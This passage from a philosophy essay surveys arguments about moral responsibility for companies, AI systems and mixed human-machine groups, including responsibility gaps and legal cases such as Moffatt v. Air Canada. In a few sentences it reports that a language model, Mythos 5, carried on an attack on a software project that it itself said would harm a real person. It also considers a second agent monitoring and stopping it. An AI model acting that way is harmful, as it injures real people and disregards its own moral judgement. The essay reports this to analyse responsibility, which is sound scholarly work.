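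So any group that shares power among its members risks either gaps in responsibility or fragmented responsibility. This helps explain why it is often hard to find the culprit in a large organisation, even when no one is hiding anything. The theorem doesn't show that the group is responsible for whatever its members are not, because it is only about individuals. And if a procedure only fragments responsibility, someone is still responsible for each part of the decision.

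Jiang and Naumov instead look for someone who is responsible for the gap. Suppose the second factory decides after the first and knows what the first has done. If the first dumps its waste, then by the strict definition no one is responsible for the dead fish. If the first had held back, the second could have saved the fish, and would have been responsible if it had not. The first factory is therefore responsible for the fact that no one is responsible for the dead fish. Their everyday example is a conference paper that no one reviews because the chair never assigned it to anyone. They prove that when agents act one after another, each acting once, someone is always responsible at some level, either for the outcome itself or for a gap in responsibility. In a company, this might be whoever set up a procedure that didn't require anyone to check the device.

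Real disasters can leave a larger gap in responsibility than the fire. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in the English Channel and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found terrible safety procedures throughout the company, which one commentator called "infected with the disease of sloppiness", but the courts never held anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. Pettit has used the case to argue for holding companies themselves responsible, and List agrees. A person who ran a ferry this way would be to blame, and List sees no good reason to treat what the company did like a natural disaster.

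### From companies to machines

For List, an agent is responsible only if it is *fit* to be held responsible, and it isn't enough that holding it responsible would be useful. A hurricane isn't responsible for the damage it does, even when the damage is enormous and no one is at fault. List adapts the three conditions for fitness that Dai took from him and Pettit, and assumes for the sake of argument that they are enough. The agent must be able to judge which of its options are right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements, it must have or be able to get the information it needs to make them, and it must have control over which option it chooses.

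A well-organised company can meet them. Its ethics committee may conclude that buying from an unsafe factory is wrong, its staff can read the inspection reports, and its board can cancel the contract. Outsiders can give reasons against the company's policy, and the company can defend or change it. Pettit calls such an agent *conversable*. A dog is also an intentional agent, but no one can deal with it in this way.

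List sees no reason in principle why a machine could not meet the same conditions, since they don't depend on what an agent is made of. He even suggests that a company is already a kind of AI system, one that runs on people and rules instead of electronics. If so, a responsible company would already be an example of a responsible artificial system.

List argues that people who build and run machines aren't responsible for everything the machines do. People are responsible for what a company or a machine does only to the extent that they carried it out, authorised it, or designed the organisation or system behind it. They may do all of this carefully and the machine may still cause harm. Parents greatly influence who their children become, but they aren't normally responsible for what the children do as adults. List admits that companies and machines differ, because a group's decisions consist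 in what its members think and do, whereas designers only influence a machine from outside. But he thinks this makes a machine more separate from the people around it than a company is.

In 2021 List did not claim that any existing machine met his conditions, and he treats it as an empirical question whether any does. Language models now often change their answers when a user gives them a good reason. But his first condition also requires an agent to respond to its own judgements. Mythos 5 did badly at this. It continued its attack on a software project in circumstances where, when asked, it usually said the attack would harm a real person.

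In *Artificial agents among us*, Laukyte (2017) had already drawn the parallel to argue that machines should have rights similar to those of companies if they meet the conditions by which we recognise companies as agents. One of those conditions is responsibility, which she tests using List and Pettit's requirements. A military robot that comes across a child soldier about to shoot civilians faces a morally important choice, but it is harder to show that the robot can judge what is at stake. List and Pettit hold that a group gets this ability from its members, and Laukyte accepts that a machine has no members. She answers that robots could learn from watching how people behave, and that we can interpret a robot's conduct as consistent with moral reasoning without asking whether the robot has a mind.

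This requirement is too weak. A robot that copied well-behaved people would meet it, and Laukyte concedes that such a robot might not understand what was right about their behaviour. She adds only that its programming need not prevent it from learning this.

List and Pettit defend a group's control over what it does by comparing its members to the neurons in a brain. Neurons produce everything a person does without depriving the person of control, and the same goes for members and their group. Laukyte extends this argument to a machine's designers. But designers, unlike neurons, are outside the thing they affect and have plans for it. List's comparison with parents is closer, although few parents plan their children in such detail.

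Laukyte also considers the objection that companies have more autonomy than machines because their members are already autonomous. She replies that a learning machine can build on the autonomy its makers gave it, and that only present technology limits how far this can go. Her reply is reasonable if autonomy means acting without supervision. But Hakli and Mäkelä's argument about designed robots concerns whether a machine's goals are its own, and more learning may not change that.

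### Responsible machines or someone to pay

List concludes that regulators should allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible, or if some person or company has taken on full liability for what they do. He wants to stop organisations from handing risky decisions to these systems and then saying that "the algorithm did it". He would similarly require powerful companies to show that they have procedures for moral judgement and enough money or insurance to pay for the harm they do.

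He describes two ways to build moral capacity into a machine. Engineers can write moral rules into it, which makes its behaviour easier to check in advance, but no one knows how to write the rules well. Or they can train it on many examples, which may capture human judgement better but makes the machine harder to check. He would also like machines to carry a recorder like an aircraft's black box, so that investigators can reconstruct their decisions. If none of this produces a responsible machine, he would make owners or operators pay for any harm it causes, even if they have done nothing wrong.

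*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on List's paper, disputes both parts of the proposal. It argues that requiring machines to be moral agents would be too demanding. Human doctors often misdiagnose patients and injure them, and a diagnostic program might do much better without being a moral agent. Regulators can test such a program and withdraw it if it proves dangerous, so banning it for failing a test of moral agency would be a mistake.

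The comment then argues that transferring liability is unfair because, when no one is fully responsible, it means picking someone and treating them as if they were. Company directors at least agreed to such a role, and they are part of the company. No one has that relation to a program that keeps learning after its makers have lost contact with it. If a company agrees to answer for its programs, this is ordinary corporate responsibility and does not depend on the parallel with machines. A no-fault insurance scheme could compensate victims without holding anyone liable.

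These are good objections to List's rule, although the comment is out of date when it says that AI able to reason is still largely conceptual. They weaken his argument about responsibility less. An insurance fund would pay the family of the woman whom the hospital's program ranked too low, but the payment wouldn't settle whether anyone deserved blame. List's own fallback has the same limit, because a hospital doesn't become blameworthy for a program's mistakes by agreeing to pay for them. The comment's point about directors matters most for premise (2), since it suggests that people may contribute something to a company that no one contributes to a machine.

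### What the members contribute

List himself raises the difficulty that a company may be able to reason about right and wrong only because its members can. He replies that it doesn't matter where the ability comes from, as long as the company as a whole has it, and that some other mechanism could produce the same ability in a machine. Many abilities can be produced by different mechanisms, as a clock can keep time with a pendulum or a quartz crystal, but his opponents deny that moral judgement is one of them. Stephanie Collins, for example, holds that a responsible agent must be capable of a felt awareness that it is about to do wrong. She accepts that companies can be responsible, but only if they have human members in whom this awareness can occur.

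A company might gradually replace all its staff with software, while its letters to customers, ethics reports and board decisions stayed the same as they would have been. List would say that if the company could deserve blame at the start, it still could after the last employee left, while Collins would say that it no longer could. Ordinary companies don't help us decide between these views, because they all have people in them. They may show that a responsible agent need not be conscious *as a whole*, but they can't show that an agent with no conscious parts could be responsible. Someone who agrees with Véliz that blame requires feeling can therefore consistently blame oil companies.

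### Whether members control the group

Other philosophers deny that companies are responsible in their own right. Pekka Mäkelä argued in 2007 that it would be unfair to hold groups responsible, because their members control them. Hakli and Mäkelä summarise the argument in their 2016 paper on robots. People form a group for a purpose of their own, which becomes the core of the group's values. They also choose its decision procedure, the group's only means of reflecting on what it does. The group can act only when its members knowingly do their parts. The members keep this control even in the discursive dilemma. If the workshop buys a device that no member wants, it does so because the members wanted a workshop that would stick to its conditions.

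This argument works only if the members' control leaves the group with none of its own. That is plausible for a workshop whose three owners can easily change the rules. It is much less plausible for an old bank with thousands of employees, whose founders died long ago. A cashier knowingly does a small part of what the bank does, but did not choose its purpose and can't change it. The employees and directors could perhaps change it if enough of them acted together through the proper channels, but a defender of group agency will say that their doing so is the bank controlling itself. Mäkelä needs to show that particular people have the control, and in a large organisation they may not.

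If Mäkelä is right, companies are not an example of responsible artificial agents, so the comparison doesn't support the idea that machines could be responsible. But it doesn't support premise (2) either. Hakli and Mäkelä concede that the argument doesn't fully carry over to robots, because a robot can at some point act without continuous human control and a group never can. They therefore turn to the robot's history and rely on Mele's theory of manipulation. Someone who excuses companies because people control them at every step can't excuse a machine that no one is controlling for the same reason.

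### Design as hidden manipulation

In 2023 Simon Courtenage took nearly the opposite view of what members do for a group. He accepts that companies can be responsible and rejects the objection from consciousness, because people blame companies without supposing they feel anything. He accepts that machines seem at first to meet the conditions for responsibility as well as companies do. But he thinks that both begin with an excuse, because people designed them, and that only companies can overcome it.

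Courtenage distinguishes between limiting what someone can do and interfering with how they choose. Suppose X secretly makes sure that Y can only do things that will hurt Z, and Y empties Z's bank account. Y may well be to blame, since Y could have wanted to do this anyway. But if X manipulates Y's mind so that Y can't even conceive of doing anything except hurting Z, Y is not to blame. Courtenage thinks design works like the second case. The makers of a facial-recognition program decide what it looks for and how it reaches its verdicts, and the program is unaware that they have done so.

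A company's founders do something similar when they write its charter. But its directors have wills of their own, which the founders didn't design. They may start to care about pollution and rewrite the company's policies. The manipulation is therefore only partial, and Courtenage holds that only total manipulation excuses an agent. A machine's developers can revise it too, but they are not parts of it, so their freedom doesn't become the machine's. Making the machine choose at random wouldn't free it, because its design would still make it follow the random result. Letting it rewrite its own code wouldn't free it either, because it would judge each change by standards from its original design.

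Courtenage must first show that designing an agent is relevantly like manipulating one. This claim faces the same difficulty as Hakli and Mäkelä's argument, since a new machine, like a newborn baby, has no will to override. People also judge their upbringing by standards they got partly from that upbringing. Courtenage complains that List's approach looks only at observable behaviour and so can't detect hidden manipulation. This is not quite fair, because List treats behaviour only as evidence of agency and explicitly excuses agents who have been brainwashed. List could agree that manipulated agents are not to blame and still deny that every designed agent is manipulated.

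Courtenage's argument also requires that the freedom of a group's members make the group free. He thinks it does, because what the group thinks and wants depends on what its members think and want. Mäkelä starts from much the same fact but concludes that the members control the group. The dependence alone doesn't settle which of them is right. In the workshop, three free people followed a rule and got a result that all of them opposed, and it is not obvious that their freedom made the workshop any freer. If it did, a machine might also become free by having a person among its parts, an idea that defenders of hybrid agents take seriously.

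Finally, the argument supports premise (2) only if every machine's design is tight enough to excuse it, and Courtenage doesn't claim this. He imagines a robot whose makers give it only the general goal of making people happy by being happy itself, and leave it to learn how from happy people. He allows that such a robot's design might be weak enough for it to be responsible, but he doesn't say how weak that is. A language model is hard to place, because much of what shapes its values comes from text its developers did not write.

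## Groups made of people and machines

An outside company had trained the program that ranked the woman with the heart attack too low, a nurse read the program's list, and managers had decided how much time the nurse had to check it. Some philosophers think that people and machines connected in such ways can form a *hybrid agent*, a group agent that includes both, and that a hybrid agent can deserve blame even if the machine alone can't. The idea appeals mainly to people who fear that machines that learn will otherwise cause harms for which no one can fairly be blamed.

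### Whether learning machines leave a gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the best-known argument for this fear in 2004. When an ordinary machine injures someone, people usually blame the operator for misusing it or the manufacturer for building it badly, and sometimes they accept that no one was at fault. Matthias thought that machines which go on learning in use are different. His argument runs roughly as follows:

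1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and can foresee what it will do.
2. A machine that learns may come to follow rules that its makers didn't write and its operators don't know.
3. So some of the harm it causes will be harm that neither its makers nor its operators could control or foresee.
4. The machine isn't responsible for this harm either.
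5. So no one is.

Hakli and Mäkelä point out in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* that considering these people together doesn't seem to help. If no engineer, manager or nurse knows what the machine will do next, they don't know it as a group either.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, rejects the argument. It first distinguishes a real gap, in which no one is to blame, from two situations that resemble one. In the first, someone who steps in chewing gum will probably never find out who dropped it, but whoever dropped it is to blame. The second is the sinking of the Herald of Free Enterprise. One crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had also made mistakes. It is hard to say how much blame each of them deserves, but the chapter assumes that several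 of them deserve some.

The chapter then disputes step 1. Suppose a man who knows he has epilepsy goes for a drive, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. He had no control over the car when it hit her, but most people would still hold him responsible, because he knew the risk and chose to take it. Similarly, a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon can't tell whom it will attack, but knows that such weapons may kill civilians. So losing control of a machine doesn't by itself excuse the person who set it going. The chapter concedes that there may still be a gap if no one could have foreseen the harm.

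This is more convincing about the weapon than about the chapter's other example, a self-driving car that hits a cyclist. By the chapter's reasoning, the car's owner is responsible because the owner knew that such accidents happen. But every driver knows that, and we don't blame a careful driver whose brakes fail without warning. People usually deserve blame only for taking unreasonable risks, and if the car drives more safely than its owner would, it is hard to see what the owner did wrong by using it.

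In *Instrumental Robots*, Köhler (2020) accepts that some machines are agents in a minimal sense, but he thinks this makes no difference to who is responsible, because people have always used minimal agents as tools. A police dog trainer must train the dogs well and warn handlers about any dangers, and a handler must protect bystanders. If the handler is careless and the dog bites a child, the handler is to blame, even though the dog decided to bite. Köhler thinks people who make and use AI systems have similar duties, and stricter ones because people have more control over a machine than over a dog. If there is a five per cent chance of injuring a bystander, it doesn't matter morally whether the risk comes from a dog or from a machine that isn't an agent.

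Köhler also answers the worry that no one can foresee what a learning machine will do. No one can predict the moves of a strong chess program, but this is harmless. If no one can predict what an armed robot will do, sending it into battle is reckless, and whoever sends it is to blame for the result. More often, a machine's makers have tested it until it is reliable, but they can't rule out a rare failure. If such a failure causes harm even though the risk was low and everyone took proper care, Köhler says the harm was an accident and no one is responsible for it.

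So step 5 may be true of some harms, but those harms are not responsibility gaps. A gap is a harm for which someone *should* answer, and no one has to answer for an accident. Peter Königs instead accepts that the gaps exist but denies that they are a problem, a position the philosopher Marc Champagne calls a compromise. The Cambridge chapter likewise argues that even a real gap need not be a moral disaster. Engineers can often stop a machine from repeating its mistake without anyone being punished, and a funeral can affirm a victim's worth without assigning blame.

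A responsibility gap could still arise if machines became able to act wrongly without deserving blame, as Semler thinks is possible. The victim would then have suffered a wrong, and it would be odd to call that an accident. But current machines create far fewer gaps than Matthias feared, so there is much less reason to look for a new agent to blame.

### Tools or partners

Sven Nyholm thinks we can find the responsible person by treating people and machines as partners. In his view, someone who supervises a self-driving car acts together with the car. He compares them to an adult who robs a bank with a child. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the robbery was the adult's idea and the adult can step in at any time, so the adult is responsible.

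Köhler agrees about who is responsible but denies that the person and the car act together. Two strangers who happen to be walking side by side are not going for a walk together. For that, they would need a shared intention, and philosophers disagree about what this is. Margaret Gilbert thinks that partners take on obligations to each other, which would exclude anything that can't have obligations. John Searle thinks that shared intention is a basic biological phenomenon, which would exclude machines altogether. Michael Bratman's account is the easiest for a machine to satisfy. According to Bratman, Anna and Ben share an intention to paint a fence if three things are true:

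- Anna intends that they paint it, and so does Ben.
- Each of them intends that they do it because of both these intentions, and in line with plans that fit together.
- All this is common knowledge between them.

A self-driving car can do its job without meeting these conditions. It only has to aim for an address, while the passenger aims to use it to get home. Likewise, the ranking program can put patients in order without having any intentions about what it and the nurse will do together.

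The AI travel agent from the earlier example is a harder case. It might keep a plan that includes the lecturer's part as well as its own, change its part when she changes hers, and tell her that it has done so. Köhler leaves open whether a machine could meet Bratman's conditions. Even if the travel agent met them, it wouldn't necessarily share responsibility for the trip. Nyholm counts the child as the bank robber's partner and still gives the responsibility to the adult.

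### Hanson's extended agencies

Hanson (2009), in *Beyond the Skin Bag*, includes machines much more fully. He begins with Eurotransplant, a computerised system that sets the order in which patients in several European countries receive donated organs. The order depends on how well donor and patient match, how long the patient has waited and how far the patient is from the donor. Hanson asks whether the databases and computers are morally responsible for the order, or only the programmers and users.

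Hanson's answer depends on who or what performs an action. A student looking up a book in a library's online catalogue needs both the data and the computer, so Hanson counts all three as a single subject, which he calls an *extended agency*. He argues that treating only individual people as subjects is a fairly recent and mostly Western habit. Many societies have held a whole clan responsible for what one member did.

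Hanson then imagines two people who plan a murder. One provokes the victim into chasing him into the street, and the other runs the victim over with a car. Hanson holds the whole extended agency responsible, meaning the two people and the car. He agrees that responsibility requires choice and awareness, which only the people have, so he doesn't think the car is responsible by itself. But he says responsibility also requires someone to have done the deed, and he thinks the people and the car did it together. He reaches the same conclusion about two people who use a rope to rescue a toddler from a well.

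Hanson gives two replies to the objection that no one punishes cars or rewards ropes. First, courts decide whether someone is guilty before they decide on a sentence, so punishment can't be what makes someone responsible. Second, he thinks people do punish extended agencies, by breaking them up. When a court suspends a reckless driver's licence, it separates the driver from the car, and when a parent takes a toy away from a child who won't share it, the parent ends "the offending toy-child relationship".

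Neither reply gives a reason to think the car deserves blame. A court that finds someone guilty is already deciding, among other things, whether they are a proper target for punishment, so the order of events in a trial doesn't separate responsibility from desert. Suspending the licence takes something from the driver but nothing from the car. Hanson says he uses "responsibility" in an unconventional sense. In an earlier paper, *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency*, he treats moral responsibility as a kind of causal responsibility. The rope was a cause of the rescue, but premise (2), that no artificial system can be morally responsible, is about deserving praise or blame.

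The philosopher Christian Neuhäuser has a more cautious version of the hybrid view. He sees no reason to treat present robots as responsible agents, partly because they can't deal with reasonable disagreement about what is right. But he thinks people can include robots in groups that are responsible. As Hakli and Mäkelä describe his view, the machines would carry some of the responsibility for their part in what the group does. This makes more sense for a hospital than for two people with a rope, because a hospital has policies and can correct its mistakes.

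### Three arguments for sharing responsibility

Hakli and Mäkelä argue in *Bad Arguments for Responsibility Sharing* (2018) that the three usual arguments for dividing responsibility between people and machines are invalid. They call these the arguments from gradual properties, from responsibility gaps and from extended agency.

According to the argument from gradual properties, the capacities needed for moral agency come in degrees, so a machine that reasons fairly well and has some control over what it does must be responsible to some degree. But there may be a minimum below which something isn't responsible at all. Voting has such a minimum: most countries let people vote at 18, and a nine-year-old doesn't get a partial vote. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025), which Hakli and Mäkelä co-wrote, describes it as the general view that responsible agency arises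 only once a person has enough maturity and control.

Hakli and Mäkelä are right that the argument is invalid as it stands. It could be repaired by adding that there is no such minimum, and some people think that even a small child is very slightly to blame for hitting someone. But the child has the beginnings of everything blame requires, and anyone who thinks blame requires feeling will deny that a machine has even the beginnings of feeling.

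The argument is appealing partly because "partly responsible" is ambiguous. One of three burglars may be only partly responsible for a burglary because the other two did most of the work, but he is as much a moral agent as they are. A child may be only partly responsible for breaking a window because she is not yet fully a moral agent. A machine can't be partly responsible in the burglar's sense unless it can deserve blame. This is why Hakli and Mäkelä hold that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't be partly responsible either.

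A terrible harm can occur without anyone deserving much blame for it. Suppose a landslide buries a village, and the council had been slightly careless in letting people build there. The disaster is far worse than anything the council did, but no one thinks that the hill must deserve the rest of the blame. The argument from responsibility gaps depends on the assumption that the total blame must match the harm, so that if the people involved deserve only a little, the machine must deserve the rest. A gap may give people a reason to want another responsible agent, but it is not evidence that there is one.

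A defender could start from a wrong instead of a harm. If someone gravely wronged the woman in the emergency department, and none of the staff gravely wronged her, then some other agent must have done it. This version is valid, but to use it we would have to know that she had been gravely wronged before we knew who had wronged her. Anyone who thinks her injury was mostly an accident will deny that she was gravely wronged.

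Hanson argues from extended agency that the murder would not have happened without the car, and that without the murder there would be nothing to be responsible for, so the responsibility belongs to a whole that includes the car. But the murder also needed a victim. If the agency responsible for a deed includes everything the deed needed, the victim is partly responsible for his own murder. Hanson says that we can ignore things that make little difference or are always present, such as the make of the car or the force of gravity, but neither is true of the victim. He could answer that the murderers did not use the victim in the way they used the car. Responsibility would then depend on who was using what, and the car would have no share in it because it wasn't using anything.

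Hanson has two other arguments for his view. In the first, he imagines a girl who learns to ride a bicycle, later drives a car and eventually becomes president, with the power to order a nuclear attack. Her responsibilities grow each time, although she is the same person and should be equally careful. He thinks the best explanation is that the subject has changed from a woman with a bicycle to a woman with a car, and then to a woman with nuclear weapons. A simpler explanation is that she can do more harm and so has heavier duties. A babysitter's responsibilities also grow when a second child arrives, without the child becoming part of the responsible subject.

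He also argues that when a machine learns, its contribution may become impossible to separate from that of the people around it, so we can only hold the whole group responsible. His example is Tierra, a program in which pieces of code copied themselves and competed for computing time. Parasites appeared that exploited larger pieces of code, some of their hosts became immune, and then new parasites got past the immunity. The original programmer could not predict any of this. But being unable to tell who contributed what is the problem of many hands, and treating all the contributors as one agent doesn't solve it. A machine's contribution is also sometimes easier to identify than a person's, as the replays of Mythos 5's attack showed.

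A machine can also be an essential part of a responsible agent without having any responsibility of its own. Telakivi and her colleagues distinguish a group made up of a person and a machine from a single person whose abilities a device extends. They imagine Mari, whose borderline personality disorder is so severe that she can't make free choices when she is upset. She starts to wear a smart shirt that helps her control her impulses, and she becomes able to choose freely in situations where she couldn't before. The shirt may therefore be what makes her responsible for what she does. But if she loses her temper anyway and hits someone, only Mari is to blame.

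### The machine, the group or the people

People who say that humans and machines are responsible together may mean any of the following:

- *The machine shares the blame.* The ranking program deserves some of it, and the nurse and the managers deserve the rest.
- *The whole group is to blame.* The hospital deserves blame for the low ranking, although the program, which is part of the hospital, deserves none.
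- *Only the people are to blame.* The nurse, the managers and the engineers each deserve blame for what they did, and there is nothing else to blame.

Only the claim that the machine shares the blame directly contradicts premise (2), and Hakli and Mäkelä have a good answer to it. Becoming part of a hospital doesn't make a program blameworthy, just as joining the police doesn't make a dog blameworthy.

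That answer doesn't refute the claim that the whole group is to blame. A hospital might be responsible even though a program it uses isn't, just as Mari can be responsible even though the shirt she wears isn't. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore need a further reason for denying that hybrid groups can be responsible. Mäkelä's older argument, that groups aren't responsible because their members control them, would provide one. But it gets weaker as machines take over more of the work, because the members then control less of what the group does.

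In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox defends the claim about the whole group but adds a condition. He starts from a scandal in Britain's National Health Service, which gave thousands of patients infected blood products despite knowing the risk. Doctors, managers and politicians all made mistakes, but perhaps none of them deserves blame on the scale of the disaster. Storrs-Fox thinks the British state does. So far this is the argument from responsibility gaps, but he also explains why the state can be blamed. An agent can be culpable only if it can grasp moral matters, and a state or company can do this through its members.

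If AI agents replaced most of a company's staff, the remaining people could still provide this grasp. But Storrs-Fox holds that an agent is culpable for an action only if it could apply its moral grasp to that particular action, so it matters which roles those people fill. Suppose the hospital has an excellent ethics committee, but the program sends patients to wards automatically and no one can intervene. The hospital understands that neglecting patients is wrong, but on this view it may not be culpable for what the program does to a particular patient. It could still be culpable for installing the program, since people made that decision and could have considered whether it was right.

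Storrs-Fox argues that we may not be able to blame the human members as a group, because they may not form a group agent by themselves. The left-handed employees of a company don't usually form a group agent, because they have no goals as a group and don't act as one. That would still be true if AI agents replaced all the right-handed employees. The people might work together only as part of an organisation that includes the machines. In that case, we would have to blame either the whole organisation or the people one by one.

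The same reasoning limits how many hybrid agents there can be. The nurse, the engineers who trained the program and the official who approved it may never have met. They share no goals and have no way of making decisions together, and only the program connects them. People who cross the same bridge every day are not a group agent, and they don't become one if we count the bridge as a member. So the hospital may be a hybrid agent, but the hospital, the company and the program together probably aren't. Hanson's view would include them all in a single extended agency, whether or not they were organised.

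### Making people answer for everything

An organisation can decide in advance who will answer for its machines, without waiting for philosophers to choose between these claims. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that public bodies should always choose people. They compare AI systems to the "muscles, sinews, and ligaments" of a bureaucracy, which increase what it can do without deciding what it should do. In their view, the machines are part of the organisation but bear none of the responsibility.

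Schmitz and Bryson want to avoid what they call *ethics sinks*. An ethics sink is a responsibility gap that no one notices because people have mistaken something for a moral agent. An official might tell a man that the system has refused his housing benefit, for example, as if this explained who was responsible for the refusal. They think that such sinks come from bad design and are not an unavoidable result of using AI. They propose three rules for preventing them:

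- Keep clear and fair lines of human accountability for every decision that involves AI.
- Make sure that people can check whether the AI system is working correctly.
- Use AI only where it doesn't stop the organisation from carrying out the law faithfully or from providing long-term stability.

The last rule reflects a worry about replacing many officials with one kind of machine. Officials have different moral outlooks, and some will question a bad instruction or report it to the public. If a single AI system did their work, this variety would disappear, and a government with bad intentions might meet less resistance.

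Schmitz and Bryson exclude machines from responsibility because machines don't respond reliably to penalties. Officials don't want to lose their jobs, status or freedom, and these aversions last. Engineers can build a system that responds to incentives, but someone can remove that response in a moment. Requiring a reliable response to penalties is less demanding than Sparrow's requirement that a machine be able to suffer, and it doesn't depend on settling whether machines are conscious.

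It is a good reason not to rely on threats to control a machine, but it concerns accountability, not whether the machine deserves blame. Someone whom no penalty could deter may still deserve blame, like the accountant in the earlier example who can't feel distress. Schmitz and Bryson assume that the purpose of responsibility is to maintain or improve society, which is the consequentialist view, but premise (2) needs the merit-based view.

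Schmitz and Bryson's rules also can't guarantee that the person who answers for a decision is the one who deserves blame. Even without machines, officials accept limits on their discretion and in return carry little or no blame for decisions they make within the rules. Responsibility passes up to elected politicians, who may know nothing about the case, and Schmitz and Bryson themselves call this a "useful fiction". But to try to protect people lower down, they say that no one can legitimately get credit or blame for an AI system's output unless people can check whether it is right, and that those who answer for it must have real discretion as well as something to lose.

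This requirement is easier to meet in some jobs than in others. If a program marks the points on which two documents disagree, a clerk can read them and see whether it is right, without knowing how the program works. If a program ranks patients in a queue, a nurse can't check a patient's place without examining the patient, and if there were time to examine everyone immediately, the hospital wouldn't need the program. The hospital could test the program on past cases, but then the people who ran the tests should answer for how well it performs, and the nurse shouldn't have to answer for each ranking.

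### Groups with no people in them

A group might also consist entirely of AI agents. Suppose a hospital uses one agent to propose who gets each free bed, a second to check the proposals against the hospital's rules, and a third to hear objections from the wards. After a few months, the agents have made further rules for themselves and set up an office to settle their disputes. This group might well count as a group agent by List and Pettit's definition, and it could make decisions that none of its members favoured.

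Storrs-Fox's account suggests that it would not be culpable if its members had no grasp of morality to contribute. But a group can sometimes do what none of its members can. No single neuron understands French, although a brain full of them may belong to someone who does. Organisation might even correct some of the failures that researchers have found in single models. If another agent had asked Mythos 5 before every step whether its attack would harm a real person, and had been able to stop it, the two together might have acted on a reason that Mythos 5 ignored when working alone. (A copy of Mythos 5 might not be much use for this, since it could accept the same bad excuses.)

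So a group of machines might be more responsive to reasons than any of its members. But organising machines into a group can add only the capacities that depend on organisation. If responsibility also requires feeling, or goals that are the agent's own, giving one of the machines the job of hearing complaints doesn't provide them. A group of AI agents is also an artificial system, so premise (2) applies to it, and people who disagree about the premise will disagree about the group for the same reasons.

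Whether the agents can be blamed as a group would depend on whether they could recognise that one of their rules was unfair and change it for that reason, not just because the new rule filled beds faster. Having offices and rules doesn't settle the question, since bees also divide up their work in complicated ways and no one blames a hive.

### Who the law makes answer

Companies have already tried to use the independence of their machines as a legal defence. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy, published on another page of the website, did not allow passengers to apply after travelling, and the airline refused to give Moffatt the money.

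Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

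The tribunal's decision required only the familiar idea that a company must take care over what it tells its customers. It does not depend on the view that a group can be responsible for what its machines do. The tribunal did treat the chatbot as part of the airline, but it also held that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page, and no one thinks that a web page is a member of a hybrid agent.

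California has now ruled out a similar defence by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, which took effect in January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the system did so autonomously. The defendant may still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that no one could have foreseen it, or that someone else was also at fault, so developers aren't automatically liable for everything their systems do. The law also leaves open whether AI systems act autonomously, because it bars the defence even when it is true.

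Daniel Gervais and John Nay argued in *Science* in 2023 that existing law may be readier than people think for companies that no human directs, and that giving AI systems a legal form would provide a clear target for legal action. If such a company had money, a court could make it pay for the harm it caused. The company would then be accountable in one sense, whether or not it could understand what it had done.

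None of this decides who deserves blame. Courts have long allowed claims against a ship itself, and can have it seized and sold to pay what is owed. This is useful when the owner is abroad, but it doesn't mean the ship did anything wrong. The law may also make a company pay when none of its staff deserves much blame, because the company can afford it and can prevent the same thing from happening again. If a legislature allowed companies run entirely by AI agents and abolished them a year later, it would change whom their victims could sue, but it is hard to believe that the machines would have deserved blame only during that year.

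## Does moving responsibility to the group give up the aims of machine ethics?

Moving moral responsibility from the machine to a group, such as a hospital, may serve some aims of machine ethics and not others. People in the field have wanted machines that behave acceptably, machines that are moral agents in their own right, a better understanding of ethics, and relief from some moral decisions.

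The answer also depends on what role the group plays in the argument. List argues that a machine could be responsible on the same grounds as a company. He uses the company only as a comparison, so if he is right, the machine is still the moral agent. Defenders of hybrid agents say that a machine can belong to a responsible group, in which case the group is the moral agent and the machine is only part of it.

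The philosopher David Gunkel, in *Mind the Gap* (2017), treats the hybrid view as a rival to machine ethics. He describes three responses to the worry that no one will be responsible for what machines do. People can insist that machines are tools, however clever, and that whoever makes or uses them must answer for the results. They can try to give machines moral capacities, which he calls machine ethics. Or they can spread responsibility over a network of people and machines. Gunkel sees advantages and costs in all three. Moving to hybrid agents would mean abandoning machine ethics if the field had to produce machines that answer for themselves, but most of its aims are less demanding.

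Suppose the hospital from the earlier example replaces the program that ranked the woman with the heart attack too low. The new program uses a language model. It reads each patient's notes, and when there are more urgent patients than doctors, it weighs how much each stands to lose by waiting, ranks them and gives its reasons.

### Behaving acceptably

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, doubt that a hospital needs a program that reasons about ethics. They distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home is in such a situation because it could hurt a frail resident, but its trainers only make it safe and reliable, and no one expects it to think about right and wrong. The same is true of Corti, an AI system that analyzes emergency calls and alerts the operator if the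 caller's breathing and speech suggest a risk of heart attack. The operator still decides what to do.

Engineers already know many ways to stop machines from hurting people, such as putting sensors on lift doors and guards on lawnmowers. If a machine is too complex to predict, people can restrict where it works, just as they keep chainsaws out of nurseries. AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, is harmless even though its designers can't predict its next move, because all it can do is play Go. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would call such machines safe, and they think that calling a robot "moral" encourages people to believe that it cares about them. On this view, better triage requires ordinary engineering ethics and good management, such as testing the program properly and giving the nurse enough time to check it.

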